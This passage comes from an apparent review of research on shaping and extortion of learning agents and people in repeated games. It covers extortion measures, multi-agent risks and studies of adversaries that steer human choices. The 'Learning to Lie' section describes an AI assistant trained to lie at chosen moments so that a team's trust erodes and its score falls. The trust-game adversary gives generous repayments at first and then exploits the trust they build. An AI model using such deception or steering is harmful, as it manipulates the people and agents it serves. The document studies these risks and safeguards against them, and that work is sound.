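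The method is less reliable when extortion succeeds completely. If the victim always cooperates, the record has no examples of what the extortioner does after cooperating alone or after mutual defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall cooperation rate. For the χ = 3 extortioner, that rate is 7/11 against a full cooperator, which gives an SSE of 0.41 and an estimated χ of 2.4, even though the true SSE is zero. Similarly, tit for tat's four probabilities fit the formula exactly with χ = 1, but its average SSE in the tournament was 0.77 because many partners cooperated and left most of its strategy unobserved. Knight and colleagues suggest measuring strategies in a noisy environment, where occasional mistakes would fill the gaps. A learner that keeps experimenting with defection would also fill them.

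### When the shaper's policy changes

Knight and colleagues' measure summarises a whole record with four probabilities, so it can be badly misleading about a shaper that changes policy. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.1, the shaper alternated between one episode of tit for tat and one of defection. The learner cooperated in 90 per cent of rounds in the tit for tat episodes and in every round of the defection episodes. Pooling many such episodes gives measured probabilities of (1, 0, 0.08, 0), an SSE of 0.20 and an estimated χ of 6.9.

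The estimated χ is close to the actual ratio of the players' gains, 6.6, but the four probabilities don't match the real shaper. They suggest a player that always cooperates after mutual cooperation, against which a full cooperator would eventually earn 3 points a round. The real shaper gives a full cooperator nothing in every second episode.

Measuring each episode separately doesn't reveal extortion either. The tit-for-tat episodes have an SSE of zero and a χ of 1, which is fair play. In the defection episodes, the shaper looks like an ordinary defector. The exploitation comes from the order of the two policies and the learner's delayed response to them.

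One simple check, which doesn't require estimating the shaper's strategy, is whether the learner averages less than P over a long stretch. Always defecting guarantees at least P, so such a learner has done worse than it could have. This check would flag ShapeLLM's learner, but not the learner in the example, which averages 1.45. It also doesn't show who is responsible, since a learner can also score below P because its own training has failed.

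The shaper's sacrifices are better evidence of its aim. When the learner in the example is cooperating 90 per cent of the time, the shaper could get 4.6 points a round by defecting again, but it returns to tit for tat and gets 2.89. A naive partner would have no reason to give up 1.71 points a round. If the shaper makes this sacrifice whenever the learner's cooperation slips, and higher payoffs follow each time, it is probably doing so to influence the learner's next update.

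An auditor would need to know roughly when the learner updates to see this pattern, and some shapers wouldn't produce it. ShapeLLM withdrew its reward for cooperation gradually and never restored it. A record of its games after training would show only a defector playing a cooperator, so an auditor would need the training history to see how the learner came to cooperate.

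## 2020 to 2026: Risks to weaker AI agents and to people who learn

The learners in the shaping experiments met the same partner over and over and couldn't leave. Most of the shapers had also practised on learners of the same kind. A system in use is open to similar treatment if it meets five conditions:

1. It deals with the same partner repeatedly.
2. It adapts to what happens in those dealings.
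3. The partner's reward covers the period after the target has adapted, so an early sacrifice can pay off.
4. The target doesn't allow for the possibility that the partner is steering it.
5. Leaving would cost the target more than staying.

A fixed extortionate strategy can work without the third condition, because someone may have chosen the strategy in advance.

### Agents, algorithms and people in 2026

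*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents already negotiate on market platforms and arrange appointments with one another. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during such work, but this gives little protection if the model adapts to what it reads. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to extort a model whose weights were also frozen. Stored memory carries the same weakness from one conversation to the next, so an agent whose notes describe a supplier as reliable may check the next offer less carefully. Unlike a naive learner, however, a language model can reason about why a partner is being generous.

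The third condition often fails for language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that the usual reinforcement-learning methods for these models treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. A model trained this way is not rewarded for making its partner easier to exploit later. A developer restores that incentive by rewarding an agent for the outcome of a long negotiation or for a year of sales to the same customer.

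When a company retrains a model on its past conversations, the other parties to those conversations can influence the next version. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design social and economic rules, warns that participants who know their behaviour will serve as training data may try to sway the result. Each participant usually has little influence, however. Averaging over just 16 games diluted a shaper's influence on Meulemans and colleagues' learners. One customer among a million would have far less influence, and might wait months for the new version. A company whose agents take part in a large share of the conversations would have more influence and more reason to use it.

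Pricing and bidding algorithms probably fit the conditions best. They can face the same rivals every day, adjust to the results, and treat those rivals as part of the market. Their owners can't easily leave the market. A rival that plans further ahead could accept low profits for a while to teach such an algorithm a response that benefits the rival later. But many competitors and changing demand would make it hard for the rival to tell whether this had worked.

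Random errors in what the learner observes don't necessarily protect it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, studied zero-sum games against *no-regret* learners, whose average payoff approaches what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. The opponent knows the learner's update rule but can't see the errors. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far, an opponent that repeats one fixed strategy can gain only a bounded total above the value of the game, under fairly mild conditions. An opponent that alternates between strategies can gain a total that grows like √T over T rounds, with or without errors, which is on the order of 100 points in 10,000 rounds, or a hundredth of a point per round. A constant learning rate can let the opponent gain a fixed amount every round. Errors do help in one case, when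 they accumulate and the learning rate falls more slowly, like 1/t^¼. The most an opponent can gain in 10,000 rounds of matching pennies then drops from the order of 1,000 points to the order of 100. These limits hold because the opponent's gain is the learner's loss. In some games where that isn't so, an opponent's gain can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even against a no-regret learner.

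People who use recommenders or AI assistants also learn from repeated interactions, and the provider may profit from how they behave months later. Unlike most learning algorithms, people can suspect that the provider has a motive. How easily they can leave depends on what they would lose, such as saved history or contacts who use the same service.

The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of target. Individual products differ.

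| Target | Repeated contact | Adapts | Partner gains from later behaviour | Ignores steering | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory | Often | During and between conversations | If developers reward long-run results | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Model retrained on conversations | Yes | Only at retraining | Mainly for large partners | Usually | Developers can discard data |
| Pricing or bidding algorithm | Constant | Continuously | Yes | Often | Yes |
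| Person using an assistant or recommender | Often daily | Yes | If the provider aims at long-run use | Sometimes | Varies |

### Adversaries trained on models of people

Machines can learn to steer people in simple tasks. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built adversaries for three such tasks. Training an adversary directly on people would have taken too many trials, so they first trained a recurrent network, the *learner model*, to predict people's choices from records of ordinary play. They then froze this model and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, with a reward that depended on the model's behaviour over the whole task. They tested the trained adversary on new people recruited online.

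| Task | People behind the learner model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target, against 50% for an even split |
| Pressing or not pressing a key | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than with random repayments |
| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with random repayments |

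All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

In the first task, each person made 100 choices between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. It rewarded the target square until the person had settled on it, then placed rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. If the person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

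The key-pressing task is weaker evidence of steering. People pressed a key for a common shape and did not press it for a rare one. The adversary chose only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the person was doing. It caused about two extra errors in 350 trials, mostly by showing more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

The trust game is the closest to the repeated dilemmas. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled amount. The person gains from sending units only if the adversary returns at least half, because a return of 25 per cent gives them three quarters of what they sent.

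The selfish adversary began with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If a person sent only about 4 units early on, it sometimes returned up to 75 per cent of the resulting 12 units to encourage larger investments. M-FOS had done much the same to naive learners. The trust game results are direct evidence that a learned policy can exploit people by changing its behaviour over time. They are less surprising because the game was short, and any selfish player would repay nothing in the last round.

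Dezfouli and colleagues also found that the adversaries did worse against learners they had not been trained on. Each adversary got the kind of learner it was trained on to choose the target option at least 70 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on human choices got *Q-learning*, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on Q-learning got the human learner model to choose it 58.1 per cent of the time.

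### A simple rule that worked as well

In a later competition using the same choice task, a hand-written algorithm did about as well as the trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the algorithm, RaCaS, which led people towards one option by rewarding it in a regular pattern. At first, every second choice of the target paid a cent, then every third, and so on. If a person tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. RaCaS mostly placed the other option's rewards when the person seemed committed to the target, and left any remainder for the final trials.

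The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, a large effect by the usual standard (Cohen's d = 1.16). The two versions of RaCaS beat the best schedule fixed in advance by only about five percentage points, so most of the bias didn't depend on responding to each person's choices.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* presents the competition as a test of whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological principles do. Technion UK (2025) reports that a schedule based on a mathematical model called CATIE was the most effective, but RaCaS, which relied on a psychological principle, scored highest in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' comparison. The two results probably differ because CATIE won among fixed schedules, while RaCaS could adapt.

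Under RaCaS, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while those who gave in to the pattern collected 24.6. Under the competing algorithms, the corresponding averages were 30.6 and 28.6. The comparison within RaCaS doesn't prove that the bias reduced people's rewards, because people who like to explore would be both less biased and more likely to find the late rewards. Only a few cents were at stake, so people had little reason to search harder.

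### An assistant that learns when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested an adversary that gave advice. Seventy-five students in 25 teams of three answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team earned the points given to those who were right.

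The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time for the first ten rounds. It then used a model of how the team's trust was changing to decide when to lie. To make a lie plausible, it agreed with the team's most accurate member in a round where that person was wrong. One version used a neural network trained on earlier teams and planned five rounds ahead. It significantly lowered the scores of the 13 teams that faced it (p < 0.01). A version based on a simpler psychological model had no clear effect on the other 12 teams (p = 0.12).

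The teams came to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done significant harm. The experiment compared the attacked rounds with the first ten, when the assistant was more honest. An assistant that made the same number of mistakes at random would have been a better comparison, because any increase in wrong answers could lower a team's score. The neural network did more harm than the simpler model (p < 0.05), which suggests that predicting trust made the attack more harmful, but the experiment can't show by how much.

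### Better bargaining or steering?

A strong negotiating agent can get better terms from a weak one just by understanding the market better, arguing more convincingly or waiting longer. If it is also shaping what the weak agent learns, its advantage should grow over repeated deals and shrink when the weak agent loses its memory of them.

If a seller's costs are 60 and the goods are worth 100 to the buyer, a price of 80 divides the gain equally. A seller who gets 88 from the first deal on is the better bargainer. Another seller might accept 76 at first, and then get 88 after the buyer has recorded in its notes that the seller is fair. If the price falls back when someone deletes the notes, this seller has been using the buyer's memory to raise the price. It isn't possible to tell these cases apart from a single negotiation or from an average over many.

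In the shaping experiments with language models, ShapeLLM and its victim were copies of the same model, so the shaper's advantage didn't come from greater capability. A smaller model trained to shape might therefore exploit a larger one that isn't prepared for it. The experiments didn't test models of unequal capability, so nobody can infer from them how often this would happen.

Musaffar and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that capability protects a model. They gave several language models records of the human games, including the teams' discussions, and asked them to divide the points. The lies significantly lowered every model's score. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly better than the human teams overall, but the lies lowered its score and that of o3-mini, another reasoning model, the most. Musaffar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two models' higher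 scores beforehand. The lies had been chosen for human teams and weren't adapted to the models' responses, so these losses are evidence that the models are vulnerable to misleading advice, but not that they were steered.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

All these tasks are small, and most give people immediate feedback. Musaffar and colleagues believe that their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, partly because it requires quick feedback on who was right. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise say that the threats they discuss, which go well beyond shaping, have not yet been widely observed in practice.

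Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that RaCaS might work less well outside the laboratory, but add that they chose many of its details arbitrarily, so a better design could have a larger effect. They compare its effect size of 1.16 with an average of 0.04 for nudges (small changes in how choices are presented), taken from a meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished failures. This comparison overstates RaCaS's advantage because the algorithm controlled every reward in a task where the options were equally good, while many nudges try to change habits that people have reasons to keep.

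A shaper needs to know its target to exploit it, which protects people more than AI agents. Anyone with access to a widely used model can practise on a copy for as long as they like before meeting the real one. Nobody can copy a person, but practising on a model of other people may be good enough. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary biased 76.4 per cent of the learner model's choices and 70 per cent of the choices made by people new to it.

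The difficulty of training a shaper protects learners mainly in complicated settings. Fung and colleagues' limit on how much experience a shaper needs grows exponentially with the size of the game. But RaCaS required no training, the trust-game adversaries needed records from only 232 people, and ShapeLLM trained on a single graphics processor. An exploiter can also target only a simple, repeated part of a complicated relationship, such as the timing of discounts.

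People's refusals also limit extortion. In the laboratory, many subjects rejected an extortioner's terms even when doing so lowered their own payoffs. *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of misleading explanations from AI advisers, found that people's trust in each task depended mainly on the current explanation and little on earlier tasks. If people judge each piece of advice afresh, a shaper can't build up much trust to exploit later. Trust also fell gradually when people repeatedly caught the AI misleading them, but a run of honest explanations restored it, which would help an adviser that mixed honesty with deception.

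People can refuse unfair treatment only when they notice it. In the choice task, they saw two squares and no opponent, so they had nobody to suspect. The selfish adversary in the trust game treated people well before it exploited them. Refusal therefore protects people better against an openly unequal split than against a partner that starts generously, and it does not protect an algorithm that maximizes only its own payoff.

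### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Designers can make a learner harder to steer. Resistant learning rules and fixed reciprocal strategies have worked in small games, although they earn less than giving in when the partner never changes. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis provide mathematical support for lowering the learning rate over time in zero-sum games, but most commercial relationships aren't zero-sum. Lowering the rate also makes the learner slower to respond to honest changes.

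A learner can also gather evidence that its partner doesn't control. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) considers a defender that learns an attacker's preferences from the attacker's own responses, which may be deliberately misleading. It proposes collecting more information while allowing for the possibility that the attacker has manipulated this too. Methods that plan for uncertainty without collecting information can't be manipulated this way, but they give up what the defender could have learned. For a model retrained on conversations, developers could apply the same idea by checking whether a new habit comes from many independent partners or mostly from one.

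Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend attacking systems in simulation before release. The best evidence for this is Lee and colleagues' DUOS. After training against purpose-built exploiters, it lost less to a new exploiter in matching pennies but did no better in the prisoner's dilemma tournament. Dezfouli and colleagues' method could serve the same purpose for products that people use, because it finds weaknesses in a model of human choice before anyone tests them on customers.

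Changing the more powerful side's goal has the most direct support from experiments with people. The fair adversary in the trust game had the same training method and learner model as the selfish one, but used them to narrow the gap in earnings. This safeguard needs the owner's consent or a rule that forces the change. Developers could also reward an agent only for its current dealings, which would remove the incentive to shape but make the agent worse at long tasks. Deleting its memory between dealings is less reliable, because a shaper such as Khan and colleagues' SHAPER can work out a learner's habits within a single long episode.

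Education and disclosure are easier to introduce, but the evidence for them is weak. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, responded to the 2020 study by urging organisations to learn what such technologies can and cannot do, and pointed to an ethics framework it had developed with the government. The teams in Musaffar and colleagues' study learned to distrust their assistant too late to prevent significant harm. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can benefit the exploiter, as it did in Wang and colleagues' long game against a fixed extortioner. A warning that the machine may change its behaviour once people trust it would be more useful against a shaper, but Wang and colleagues' experiment didn't test such a warning.

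Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn regulators that a company could meet strict rules and still influence people harmfully through small changes in how it presents choices. Regulators would miss this influence if they inspected each change separately. They could instead compare the choices and losses of people who use the adaptive system with those of people randomly assigned a version that doesn't adapt. The competition used a similar comparison, and several hundred people per algorithm were enough to detect differences of a few percentage points.

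People and AI agents would be harder to exploit if they could leave more easily, for example by taking their records to a competitor. The evidence for this is indirect. In Hilbe and colleagues' 2016 experiment, there was more extortion when one player could replace the others, but no version of the experiment let those others leave for a different partner.
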